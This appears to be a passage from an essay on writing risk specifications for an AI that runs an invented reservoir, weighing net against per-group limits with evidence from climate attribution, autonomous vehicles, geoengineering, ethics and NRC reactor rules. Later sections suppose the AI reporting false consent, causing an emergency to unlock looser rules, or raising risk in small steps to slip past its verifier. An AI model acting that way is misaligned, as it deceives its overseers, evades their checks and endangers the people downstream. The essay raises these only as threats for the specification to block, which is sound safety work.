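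One way to estimate the ratio is to fit an extreme-value distribution to past observations and let it shift with the global average temperature. Scientists then use it to calculate the event's probability at today's temperature and at a cooler one. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023) examines this method, which assumes that the statistical link with global temperature reflects the effect of human-caused warming. The other way is to run climate models with and without human-caused warming and compare how often the event occurs.

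World Weather Attribution, an initiative that publishes rapid studies, uses both. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes its procedure. The scientists define the event first, then analyse the observations, evaluate the models and combine the results of several models and methods. To evaluate a model, they check whether it reproduces the observed seasons and spatial patterns, and whether its extremes have a statistical distribution similar to that of real ones. They leave out models that perform badly.

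A verifier could adopt most of this procedure, including the rule that a model must pass a test against observations before its results count. But observations can only test a model of the world as it is. Nobody can observe today's climate without the warming, or the reservoir at a higher water level before somebody raises it, so a model that gets the present level right may still be wrong about the higher one.

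Attribution studies also report falls in probability. *The most extreme cold snaps are set to disappear*, from the French climate institute IPSL, reports that a cold spell like France's in February 2012 would have been about four times as likely without human influence. *Recent extreme cold waves are likely not to happen again this century* (Ribes, Robin and colleagues, 2025) examines four cold spells since 2010 and finds that each typically had a 50% to 90% chance of not recurring by 2100 under intermediate emissions.

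The scientists don't subtract these falls from the rises. The Climate Centre's *New studies* (2024) reports that World Weather Attribution published two studies in the same week of January 2024. One found that warming had made extreme cold in Scandinavia less likely, and the other found that it had made winter storms in Eastern Europe wetter. The group reported the results separately, as in a risk vector, and didn't offset one against the other. This is partly because attribution scientists study what caused an event, not whether to permit something, so they don't need a total.

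World Weather Attribution's *Extreme cold will still occur in Northern Europe, although less often* also warns that people may prepare less for cold as it becomes rarer, leaving them more vulnerable when it comes. An offset at the reservoir could shrink in the same way. If blackouts became half as frequent and the city closed some of its emergency cooling centres, each remaining blackout might kill more people. If each killed 400 people instead of 300, high water would no longer save any lives, even if every simulated probability were correct.

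## Who carries the risk that has been moved?

High water at the invented reservoir saves half a life a year on average, but it protects people in the city by endangering people in the valley. A dam failure kills half of the valley's 20,000 residents, and high water doubles the average valley resident's yearly risk of dying in one, from 50 in a million at the present water level to 100 in a million. A blackout kills 300 of the city's 2 million residents, and high water halves the average city resident's yearly risk of dying in one, from 1.5 to 0.75 in a million.

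High water transfers risk, in the broad sense, from city residents to valley residents. A valley resident already faces 33 times the risk of a city resident, and high water raises that ratio to 133. It increases each valley resident's chance of death by 50 in a million and reduces each city resident's by 0.75 in a million. Fewer people die in total only because the city has 100 residents for every one in the valley.

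### Self-driving cars that are safer on average

Engineers and lawyers have argued about this kind of transfer mostly when discussing self-driving cars. The industry's usual standard is "positive risk balance", which requires a computer driver to cause no more harm overall than human drivers. A German government commission proposed it in 2017 as a condition for licensing. In the terms of the reservoir example, it is a net bound with human driving as the baseline.

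Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. Three of the cases they discuss would meet this standard. In one hypothetical, self-driving cars halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The third comes from the researcher Noah Goodall, whom they quote as doubting that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

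The stop-sign case differs from the others because it needn't move risk from one group to another. Pedestrians are much safer than before, and the objection seems to be that the car broke the law. Koopman and Widen point out that courts don't accept 40 years of good driving as an excuse for running a red light, and they want the same standard for computers. A limit on each group's risk wouldn't address this objection.

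Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a purer transfer of risk, in which robotaxis never kill their wealthy passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. Drivers in the United States killed about 7,500 pedestrians in 2022, out of some 40,000 road deaths, so tripling pedestrian deaths while eliminating all others would still cut the total by more than 40%. Koopman thinks giving pedestrians a higher weight wouldn't solve the problem, because any single weighted score can still let safety gains for one group offset harm to another. He wants separate limits, including one on any substantial rise in risk for an identifiable group.

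These cases are thought experiments, and much of the argument is a prediction that the public would reject such outcomes. There is little evidence of real transfers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. But the district is one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency services, so robotaxis would get in firefighters' way more often there even if they drove equally well everywhere.

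Data from the robotaxi company Waymo suggest that its cars made every measured group of road users safer. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The department warns that other operators may do worse. The figures cover injuries, not deaths. Koopman and Widen put the American average at one death per 74 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would have caused less than one death over the 56.7 million miles studied.

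Deaths within a small group take even longer to measure. If a group accounts for 2% of road deaths, detecting a doubling of its risk takes about 50 times as many miles as detecting a doubling of the total.

### Risk subsidies and risks to future people

A safety feature can also offset the added risk of a dangerous one. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars with a death rate 10% lower than that of ordinary cars, only because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the computer driver makes the same car more dangerous, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the emergency braking. They call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although their cars were still much safer than the average American car.

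The larger spillway at the reservoir could likewise offset the added risk from high water. Once the spillway was built, raising the water would double a valley resident's yearly risk from 1.25 to 2.5 in 100,000, which is still half of today's. Whether this counts as an improvement or an imposition depends on whether the baseline includes the spillway. It should if the engineers would build the spillway anyway. If they would build it only in exchange for high water, the valley is better off with both than with neither.

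Risk can also move from future people to present ones. A developer who puts immature self-driving cars on the road puts today's pedestrians at risk so that later ones will be safer. Koopman and Widen regard this as ethically controversial, partly because the later benefit is uncertain.

In a single crash, a car can deliberately move risk from one person to another. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car about to hurt somebody may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but may not steer towards anyone its current path would miss. It couldn't swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that this rule probably leads to more deaths in some cases. The rule follows the German commission, which opposed sacrificing bystanders for the people in the car, although the commission left some room for reducing the number of innocent victims.

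### What British and European rules require

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by 14 independent experts appointed by the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, face more risk from self-driving vehicles than from conventional driving. This limit applies to each new model and each software update, so a company can't offset a dangerous version with its safer ones. Less congestion or pollution can't make up for an increase in physical harm either.

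The experts also recommend using self-driving vehicles to reduce existing inequalities. If cyclists' share of road deaths is far larger than their share of time on the road, regulators could require the cars to take extra care around cyclists. This recommendation can conflict with the previous one. Lowering the water at the reservoir without adding generators would halve the valley's risk, to 2.5 in 100,000, and raise a city resident's from 1.5 to 1.65 in a million. This would narrow the gap between the two risks and save lives overall, but a rule against any increase for any group would forbid it.

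The report is advisory, but Britain is closer to a binding rule. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, and the Department for Transport issued a draft in June 2026. Its introduction states the belief that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users. The draft principle itself is weaker, because it would have vehicles avoid only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users."

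The word "disproportionate" leaves open the main question of what the increase in risk is compared with. If it is compared with the increase for other groups, Goodall's 100 extra pedestrian deaths would probably break the rule. If it is compared with the lives saved, they might not, and the principle would become a loose kind of net bound. The draft sets no numerical limit. The department doesn't expect the first deployments to produce enough data to check one, and considers a fair benchmark hard to set.

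Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, say their law firm asked for stronger wording, including express recognition in the principles of vulnerable road users as a group. The firm considers a duty to "be considerate around" them too weak. The consultation closed on 9 September (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026), and the principles still need Parliament's approval (techUK, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

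A United Nations forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation in July, which started a six-month period for objections. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the general standard is that automated driving systems must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard compares the system with a human driver but doesn't separately limit the risk to each group.

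### Who would lose from solar geoengineering?

Climate scientists have used ensembles to measure redistribution directly. Solar geoengineering would counter greenhouse warming by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It can't restore temperature and rainfall everywhere at once, so some places might end up further from their old climate than warming alone would take them.

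In *A simple model to account for regional inequalities in the effectiveness of solar radiation management*, Moreno-Cruz, Ricke and Keith (2012) used an ensemble from one climate model to calculate how well a single global level of dimming could suit different regions. When they weighted regions by population, the best level for temperature compensated for 99% of the changes, and the best level for rainfall compensated for 97%. They concluded that inequality was a smaller problem than often assumed. But these percentages combine gains and losses across regions, as a net bound does.

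Testing each region separately gives a less reassuring result. *A multi-model assessment of regional climate disparities caused by solar geoengineering* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2014) divided most of the world's land into 22 regions. Moderate dimming brought temperatures closer to their pre-industrial values in every region and every model. But all except one model had at least one region where no amount of dimming brought rainfall closer to its pre-industrial value. A no-increase rule for each region's rainfall would therefore have forbidden any geoengineering in nearly every model. On most measures that combined temperature and rainfall, moderate dimming helped all 22 regions, so letting an improvement in one offset a worsening in the other within a region usually removed the conflict.

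Irvine, Emanuel and colleagues (2019), in *Halving warming with idealized solar geoengineering moderates key climate hazards*, looked at much smaller areas but simulated less cooling, with only enough dimming to halve the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Dimming worsened the change in water availability or extreme rainfall on less than 0.4% of ice-free land. That is up to about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain, and would be home to some 30 million people at the world's average population density.

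The 2019 study represented geoengineering as a slightly dimmer sun. Irvine and Keith repeated the analysis in 2020 with simulated particles in the stratosphere, and the share of land with a worse change in water availability rose to 1.3%. These places became wetter. Irvine and Keith counted a place as worse off only if its change was significantly larger, so with a smaller ensemble they could have counted fewer such places simply because the differences were harder to detect.

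Distance from the old climate is also a poor measure of harm. In *Solar geoengineering could redistribute malaria risk in developing countries*, Carlson, Colwell and colleagues (2022) found that cooling the tropics could protect people in the East African highlands from malaria but increase transmission in lowland Africa and southern Asia. Extreme warming would make some places too hot for transmission, reducing the number of people at risk by nearly 1 billion by 2070, and geoengineering would cancel that reduction. A region could therefore return to its old temperature and still have more malaria than it would have without geoengineering.

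*Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1°C of cooling would prevent over 400,000 deaths a year around 2080, although the uncertainty range includes a rise in total deaths. Deaths would fall in hotter, poorer regions and rise in cooler, richer ones. If the central estimate is right, cooling would move risk from worse-off people to better-off people, the opposite of the transfer at the reservoir. A strict no-increase rule would still forbid it.

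### Should it matter whose risk rises?

In 1955, Harsanyi argued mathematically for considering only the total. He assumed that individuals and society should both evaluate risky options by expected utility, and that society should be indifferent between two options if every individual is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone's death counts equally and nothing else matters, high water ranks higher by that sum.

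The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the sum leaves out whether people get a fair chance. Suppose two identical reservoirs stood above two identical valleys, and the city needed high water in only one reservoir. Keeping the same reservoir high every year would give the two valleys yearly risks of 10 and 5 in 100,000. Choosing the reservoir by a coin toss each year would give both valleys a risk of 7.5 in 100,000. Expected deaths are the same, so Harsanyi's sum ranks the two policies equally, but Diamond would choose the coin toss. His objection doesn't settle the original case, where there is only one valley and no lottery can share its risk with the city.

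Someone could instead give more weight to reducing risk for people who are worse off. High water adds one expected death in the valley and prevents 1.5 in the city. High water therefore fails if risk to the valley counts for more than 1.5 times as much as risk to the city, which isn't much extra weight when valley residents face 33 times the risk.

But this reasoning is based on people's chances before anything happens. If priority depends on how people's lives actually turn out, somebody who dies in a heatwave is as badly off as somebody of the same age who drowns, and high water is again the better choice. Age could change this, because heat kills mostly old people, while a flood kills people of all ages. If each flood victim lost 40 years of life and each blackout victim lost 10 (invented figures), high water would take 40 years of life annually and save only 15.

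Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon reject adding together different people's objections. On their view, an action is wrong if anyone could reasonably object, on her own behalf, to the principle that allows it. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends the ex ante view, on which these objections should depend on people's prospects before the outcome is known. He considers a million children with a deadly virus. One vaccine gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete recovery, while another would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. About 1,000 children will die if everyone gets the first vaccine, but it may still offer each child the better prospect, so it can be justified to all of them.

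High water can't be justified in that way, because it worsens the prospects of everyone in the valley. A valley resident can object that high water raises her yearly risk of death by 50 in a million, while a city resident's objection to the present level concerns 0.75 in a million. The valley resident's objection is much stronger, however many people live in the city.

Completely ignoring how many people are affected is hard to accept. If the city had 200 million residents and each still gained 0.75 in a million, high water would save 150 lives a year in the city for each life lost in the valley, and it would still be unacceptable under the argument. Frick treats contractualism as only one part of morality and holds that concern for total well-being can sometimes outweigh it.

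He also requires each deliberate step in a plan that unfolds in stages to be justifiable when it is taken. Without this condition, a lottery that selected a few people for lethal medical experiments would be acceptable if the results gave everyone better odds. The condition would also rule out the reservoir lottery that occasionally has the AI destroy the dam, and it explains what may be wrong with the ambulance in MacAskill and Mogensen's discussion.

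| Rule applied to the invented reservoir | High water | Low water, no generators |
|---|---|---|
| Lower total deaths than now | Passes | Passes |
| Valley risk counts double | Fails | Passes |
| Strongest individual objection wins | Fails | Passes |
| No increase for either group | Fails | Fails |

### Equal risks and large disasters

One might hope to protect the valley by preferring equal risks and also giving extra weight to large disasters. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these preferences can conflict. Suppose two people face independent risks of death, p and q, with a fixed sum. If society scores each outcome as the number of deaths raised to the power g, the expected score is

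p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) + 2ᵍpq = (p + q) + (2ᵍ − 2)pq

For a fixed sum, the product pq is largest when the two risks are equal. Equal risks therefore give a lower score only if 2ᵍ is less than 2, that is, if g is below 1. But a g below 1 represents the opposite of an aversion to catastrophes. For example, exactly one person dies if one of the two is certain to die and the other is safe, but if each has an independent 50% chance of dying, there is a 25% chance that both die.

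Society can still care about both equality and catastrophes, but it can't express both through a score that depends only on the death toll. It needs a separate term or limit for the distribution of risk.

At the reservoir, both concerns are reasons to lower the water. The valley's residents have the highest risk because they could all be caught in the same disaster, so lowering the water makes risks more equal and the large disaster less likely. Keeney's result assumes independent risks, but the risks of people below the same dam are strongly dependent.

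### Offsets that reach the same people

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity argue that an action that imposes too much risk can sometimes become permissible if the person also does something that reduces risk by the same amount. One application is to people who pay to offset their greenhouse gas emissions.

Offsetting suits carbon dioxide because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so removing a tonne soon after emitting one leaves almost everybody's risk unchanged. Preventing blackouts protects people in the city, but however many it saves, the valley's residents are still twice as likely to drown.

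Suppose the dam's operator combined high water with sirens and evacuation routes that cut the deaths in a dam failure from 10,000 to 4,000. A valley resident's yearly risk of death would fall from 5 to 4 in 100,000, although the dam would fail twice as often. Expected deaths would be 2.3 a year. This offset seems much easier to defend, since the people who face the extra floods also get the protection. But they would lose their homes twice as often, so a specification that counted only deaths would miss part of the harm from high water.

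### Limiting each group's risk

A specification can include a limit on each group's average risk. Let mᵢⱼ be the number of people in group j who die if event i happens, and let Nⱼ be the size of the group. Its members' average risk is

rⱼ = (m₁ⱼp₁ + m₂ⱼp₂ + … + mₖⱼpₖ) / Nⱼ

The specification can put a ceiling on rⱼ or limit its increase over the baseline. Both constraints are linear in the event probabilities as long as the death tolls are fixed, so the methods for checking several limits still apply. If part of a plan changes the tolls, as the sirens do, the verifier has to count deaths by group in the simulations.

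High water with sirens would meet a limit that forbids any increase in the valley's overall risk, but it would violate a limit that forbids any increase in the probability of dam failure. A limit on a group's overall risk allows one risk to those people to offset another, while a limit on each event's probability doesn't. Being able to offset risks would also benefit Graham and Wiener's patient, who takes a drug that prevents heart attacks but can cause internal bleeding.

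The limits depend on how the specification draws the groups. If it merged the valley and the city into one group, average risk would fall and high water would pass, just as it does under a net bound. Splitting a group makes its ceiling harder to meet, because at least one part has a risk at least as high as the group's average, whereas splitting a harm event makes a ceiling easier to meet.

Dividing people into finer groups might not help the valley. Suppose all 300 victims of a blackout come from 20,000 frail city residents who depend on cooling or medical equipment. Their yearly risk is 15 in 100,000 at the present level, three times the valley's average, and high water cuts it to 7.5. These residents are then the worst off, and they gain more from high water than valley residents lose.

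Suppose a dam failure would kill all 8,000 valley residents who live beside the river and 2,000 of the 12,000 who live on the slopes. The riverside residents' risk then rises from 10 to 20 in 100,000, an increase larger than the reduction in the frail residents' risk.

| Invented groups (risks per 100,000 a year) | Largest rise | Largest fall | Highest risk now | Highest risk with high water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
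| Valley; city | 5 | 0.075 | 5 | 10 |
| Valley; frail city residents; rest of city | 5 | 7.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Riverside; slopes; frail city residents; rest of city | 10 | 7.5 | 15 | 20 |

Both the strongest individual objection and the highest risk count against high water with the first and third sets of groups, and in favour of it with the second. A no-increase limit rules it out in all three cases. Applying the contractualist argument or the priority view therefore requires information about individuals that a citywide average does not show.

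A no-increase limit becomes impossible to meet if the groups are defined finely enough. The sirens lower the valley's average risk, but a deaf resident who can't hear them might still face twice her old risk. A group could even be the people who die in one particular simulated flood, whose risk in that future is 100%. Groups should therefore be defined only by facts that people could know before the simulation runs, such as where someone lives or whether she needs electricity for a ventilator.

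Limits on the risk added to each individual can work if they allow a small tolerance. If no action may add more than 1 in a million to anybody's yearly risk, the engineer's drive to inspect the dam passes easily, because its small risk is spread over everyone on the road. High water adds 50 times that limit to the average valley resident's risk, so it fails. But a limit on individual risk can still allow a great deal of harm in total. An extra 1 in a million for each of 8 billion people comes to 8,000 deaths a year.

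A ceiling on risk could do more for the valley. Dutch flood law, for instance, aims by 2050 to limit the yearly chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for everyone who lives behind the country's main flood defences. The valley's risk exceeds that limit even at the present water level, so the same ceiling would require the operator to reduce the risk, not just keep it from rising.

### Consent and compensation

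People often accept extra risk for themselves, so a limit that protects the valley could allow its residents to waive it. Requiring all 20,000 to agree would in effect rule out a waiver. If each had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 2 in a billion. A majority vote is practical, but the 12,000 people on the slopes could outvote the 8,000 beside the river, whose risk is six times as high.

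Consultations can also miss the people most affected. The Department for Transport's 2026 summary of responses to its earlier call for evidence on self-driving vehicles lists 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Eleven came from safety and road-user groups and none from disability groups, although the draft principles specifically identify disabled people as more at risk.

The city could afford to compensate the valley for the risk from the reservoir. At the $8 million value of a statistical life that American regulators have used, the extra risk costs each valley resident $400 a year, or $8 million in total. The lower risk of a blackout is worth $6 a year to each city resident, or $12 million in total. Every city resident could pay the valley $4 a year and still be $2 better off. If the valley's residents valued their safety at this rate, keeping the water high and paying them would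 leave nobody worse off before the outcome is known, and the contractualist objection would disappear.

The valley has to actually receive the payment, though. A net bound permits high water because the city gains enough to compensate the valley, whether or not it does. The European experts count as an injustice a burden unduly imposed on somebody "without adequate compensation", and they recommend fair payment for crash victims, possibly through insurance that pays whoever is at fault. Payment after a disaster can't compensate the dead, and it works less well for a dam than for a car crash. At $8 million for each death, a dam failure would create claims of $80 billion, more than a local operator could pay.

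Putting a price on risk can also shift it towards the poor. Koopman and Widen note that people injured in historically disadvantaged areas are likely to receive less compensation than those injured elsewhere, so a company that minimised its costs would have a reason to test dangerous cars there. If the reservoir's operator could choose among several valleys and paid whatever residents would accept, it would probably raise the water above the poorest one. A ceiling on individual risk that nobody could waive for payment would limit this shift.

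Children can't consent, and people who move to the valley later won't have been asked. An agreement could therefore expire after a few years, with the limit returning to 5 in 100,000 unless the residents renewed it. The verifier would need a record of the agreement from a public body, because otherwise an AI could raise the water by reporting consent that the residents never gave.

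## Can separate limits and a net limit be combined?

A specification can include both separate limits and a net limit, and require an action to meet all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar when a company wants to change a reactor. It limits the frequencies of two kinds of accident separately, and within each kind it sometimes lets a decrease in risk from one cause offset an increase from another.

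### Two accident frequencies

The NRC describes its approach in the current version of Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). A company that needs permission for a change can support its request with a model of the chains of failures that could lead to an accident. The model estimates two yearly frequencies. Core damage frequency covers all accidents that damage the reactor core, and large early release frequency covers those that also release radioactive material before emergency services can protect people nearby.

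| Increase caused by the change, per reactor per year | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Very small: the NRC considers the request without a calculation of the total | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Small: the NRC considers it only if the total is below the figure in the next row | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| Highest total for a small increase | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
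| Larger: the NRC would not normally consider it | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million |

A change has to meet both limits. If it made core damage rarer but pushed the frequency of early failure of the containment building over its limit, the reduction in core damage couldn't make up for the breach. Within each limit, a decrease in risk from one cause can offset an increase from another, because each frequency is a sum over many causes, such as fires, floods and burst pipes.

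The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate and uses judgement near them. But where companies can approve their own changes, they must treat the limits as firm. The same distinction would suit an AI system. A verifier working alone should apply the limits strictly, and only people should be able to make exceptions.

Besides meeting the numerical limits, the company must preserve safety margins and "defense in depth", which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC wants these layers partly because no model includes every possible failure. At the reservoir, a comparable rule might require a second power supply for the gates, regardless of the simulation results.

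### Combined change requests

A company can submit several changes together as a "combined change request", even if some of them increase risk. The NRC compares their overall effect with the limits in the table, but it also sets conditions on using risk decreases to offset increases.

If any change in the request increases risk, the company has to quantify each change's effect and address its uncertainty. The request shouldn't increase the risk from any significant accident sequence, meaning a chain of failures that already contributes a lot to the total risk. Elsewhere, the guide gives more than 5% of the total as an example of a significant contribution. The request also shouldn't create a significant new sequence or make a minor one frequent enough to become significant. The changes should normally be related, such as by affecting the same system, although the NRC may accept unrelated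 ones.

Another condition is that a company shouldn't offset an increase in risk from likelier events, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator, with a reduction in risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The guide doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that estimates for rare events are less certain, so the company would be using a speculative reduction in risk to justify a well-measured increase.

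### Have the rules changed in 2026?

The NRC issued a related guide, Regulatory Guide 1.261, in June 2026. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), it endorses an alternative way to evaluate changes at plants licensed through a newer method, which relies more on risk models. The NRC's *TIRICE and TIMaSC* explains that this process determines whether a company needs permission for certain changes. Guide 1.174 applies to changes that do need permission at light-water reactors, the usual American type, so the new guide doesn't alter the conditions for combined requests.

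A rule the NRC proposed in July, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, could matter more. It would let companies use calculated risks to show that a change is small enough to make without permission. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert advisers, gives the proposed limits in its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). An increase would have to be below 5 in 10 million a year for core damage and 5 in 100 million for a large early release, half the Guide 1.174 limits for a very small increase. Cumulative risk would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release.

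The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the proposal overall but warns that companies would get little guidance on judging whether safety margins and defense in depth remain adequate. NRC staff now check this when they review requests under Guide 1.174. The committee recommends that the NRC look closely at these judgements when it audits the first changes that companies approve for themselves.

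The rule isn't final yet, but a forum post by Marlin (2026), *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, gives December as the expected date. In August, the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) proposed ways to develop more comprehensive risk measures for nuclear plants. Neither proposal appears to change the conditions for combined requests.

### Would the NRC's conditions allow high water?

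One could apply the NRC's approach to the invented reservoir by setting separate limits for dam failure and blackouts, as the NRC does for its two accident frequencies. Fewer blackouts then couldn't offset a higher risk of dam failure. High water adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of dam failure, which is 10 times the largest increase the NRC would normally consider for core damage and 100 times the largest it would normally consider for a large early release.

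The case for high water is stronger if we treat expected deaths from both events as a single total. High water then resembles a combined change request that adds 1.0 expected death a year from dam failure and removes 1.5 from blackouts. We know the size of both effects, and there is no new kind of accident. The condition on likelihood isn't a problem either, because the risk that increases comes from the rarer event.

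However, the dam's share of expected deaths rises from 25% to 57%. If dam failure counts as a minor contributor today because blackouts are expected to kill three times as many people, high water makes it the main one, which breaks the condition on minor contributors. If instead a 25% share is significant, as the NRC's 5% example suggests, high water breaks the condition against increasing the risk from a significant contributor.

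The condition on likelihood would instead rule out lowering the water without adding generators, because that plan increases the risk from the likelier event, a blackout, to reduce the risk from the rarer one. Second-order dominance gives the opposite results, accepting low water and rejecting high water.

The likelihood condition makes more sense for reactors, because the events it compares all lead to the same outcome, core damage. At the reservoir, the rarer event is also much deadlier. The condition also protects only against overestimating a benefit that depends on rare events, whereas the benefit of high water is easy to measure and the harm is uncertain.

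### A combined specification

A specification that combines the limits has three parts:

pᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every event i

pᵢ − bᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every event i

w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ ≤ C

The ceilings, increase limits and net bound described earlier are all linear, so the methods for checking several limits at once still work when the three are combined.

Suppose the reservoir's ceilings on annual probability are 1.5 in 10,000 for dam failure and 1.5 in 100 for a blackout. An action may raise the probability of dam failure by up to 3 in 1 million and that of a blackout by up to 1 in 10,000. Each of these maximum increases would add 0.03 expected deaths a year. The net limit is 4.0 expected deaths.

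| Invented plan | Dam failures per 10,000 years | Blackouts per 10,000 years | Expected deaths a year | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | 1 | 100 | 4.0 | None |
| High water | 2 | 50 | 3.5 | Dam ceiling, dam increase |
| Coin toss between the two | 1.5 | 75 | 3.75 | Dam increase |
| High water, sirens | 2 | 50 | 2.3 | Dam ceiling, dam increase |
| High water, larger spillway | 0.5 | 50 | 2.0 | None |
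| Low water alone | 0.5 | 110 | 3.8 | Blackout increase |
| Low water, generators | 0.5 | 100.5 | 3.5 | None |
| Less maintenance | 1.03 | 101 | 4.06 | Net limit |

Three plans satisfy all the limits: keeping the present level, building the larger spillway and raising the water, and adding generators and lowering the water. The net limit is useful because it alone rules out reducing maintenance, which increases both risks by exactly the permitted amount. The ceilings currently exclude no further plans, since the increase limits are tighter, but they would matter if the baseline rose.

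The increase limit dᵢ is the most additional risk of event i that any offset can justify. Low water with generators causes slightly more blackouts, which a strict no-increase rule would forbid. The combined specification permits this option because the increase is small and the safer dam more than makes up for it. If the designer raised the dam's increase limit to 1 in 10,000 and its ceiling to 2 in 10,000, high water would pass too. Combining the rules therefore lets a designer allow some offsets without allowing all of them, but the designer still has to decide how much offsetting to allow.

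The specification also rules out high water with sirens, which a limit on the valley's overall risk would allow. Sirens save lives only if they work and people leave in time, so the NRC would probably still prefer the spillway. It generally wants safety to depend on engineered equipment and warns companies against relying too heavily on procedures and training to make up for weaker equipment.

### When every option breaks a limit

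Sometimes no option meets the specification, including doing nothing. Suppose a gate jams at the invented reservoir during a wet year, and the AI has three options. The table gives each probability as a yearly rate, with its multiple of the ceiling in brackets.

| Invented emergency option | Dam failure, in 10,000 | Blackout, in 10,000 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the water | 6 (4.0) | 100 (0.67) | 9.0 |
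| Release some water | 3 (2.0) | 300 (2.0) | 12.0 |
| Release most of the water | 1.8 (1.2) | 600 (4.0) | 19.8 |

The verifier rejects all three options, but the controller still has to choose one. It could minimise the largest relative breach, which means finding the smallest number t for which some option satisfies pᵢ ≤ t × cᵢ for every event. The controller would then release some water, because that keeps each risk to at most twice its ceiling.

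This rule treats breaches as equally bad if they are the same multiple of their ceilings. But doubling a risk from its ceiling adds 1.5 expected deaths a year for dam failure and 4.5 for blackouts. The ceilings therefore act as severity weights, which the people who chose them may not have intended. An event with a very strict ceiling could also dominate the decision. If an option raised some minor risk from its ceiling of 1 in 1 billion to 5 in 1 billion, the controller would rank it below an option that raised the risk of dam failure to four times its ceiling.

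People could instead rank the limits in advance. If protecting the dam came first, the controller would release most of the water. Compared with releasing only some, this prevents 1.2 dam failures every 10,000 years but causes 300 more blackouts, or 250 for each dam failure prevented. In terms of deaths, one dam failure is only as bad as 33 blackouts. A second, looser ceiling for emergencies would help. If that ceiling were 3 in 10,000, the controller would give the dam priority only until its risk fell to that level and then minimise blackouts, so it would release only some of the water.

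Minimising expected deaths gives a third answer, which is to leave the water alone and accept four times the ceiling for dam failure.

If the AI refers the decision to people, they may find an option it doesn't have, such as evacuating the valley. Referral works well for slow problems. If a reactor's total risk of core damage appears to be well above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the focus to be on reducing it. A change that clearly reduces the risk is still acceptable in that respect, even if the total remains too high. A company whose figures approach or slightly exceed the limits has to discuss the benefits of its proposal and whether it could achieve them with less risk.

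A flood may not leave time for that discussion. The most practical solution is probably to agree in advance on a ranking with emergency ceilings, which the controller follows while it alerts people who can overrule it. For an ageing dam whose risk has slowly risen above its ceiling, referral should be enough.

Because emergency rules are looser than ordinary ones, an AI might benefit from causing an emergency. It could let the reservoir fill until every option broke a limit, then do something the ordinary rules forbid. The verifier therefore needs to check whether an action leaves acceptable options for later. Control engineers call a controller recursively feasible if having an acceptable option now guarantees having one at the next step. No controller can guarantee this against every possible flood, but the specification can limit the probability of running out of acceptable options.

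### Small increases add up

If the verifier updates the baseline after every action, an AI could raise the water in small steps, each of which adds 3 in 1 million to the risk of dam failure and prevents 1.5 blackouts every 10,000 years. Each step meets the increase limits and saves lives on average, so it also meets the net limit. After about 33 steps, the reservoir would be at the high level that the verifier rejected as a single action. The ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000 would stop this after 16 steps, but by then the risk of dam failure would have risen by almost half.

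A cumulative budget would stop it sooner. If Δᵢ(t) is the change that action t makes to the probability of event i, the specification can require

Δᵢ(1) + Δᵢ(2) + … + Δᵢ(n) ≤ Dᵢ

for all the actions in a given period, such as ten years. With a budget of 10 in 1 million for dam failure, the AI could take only three of the steps.

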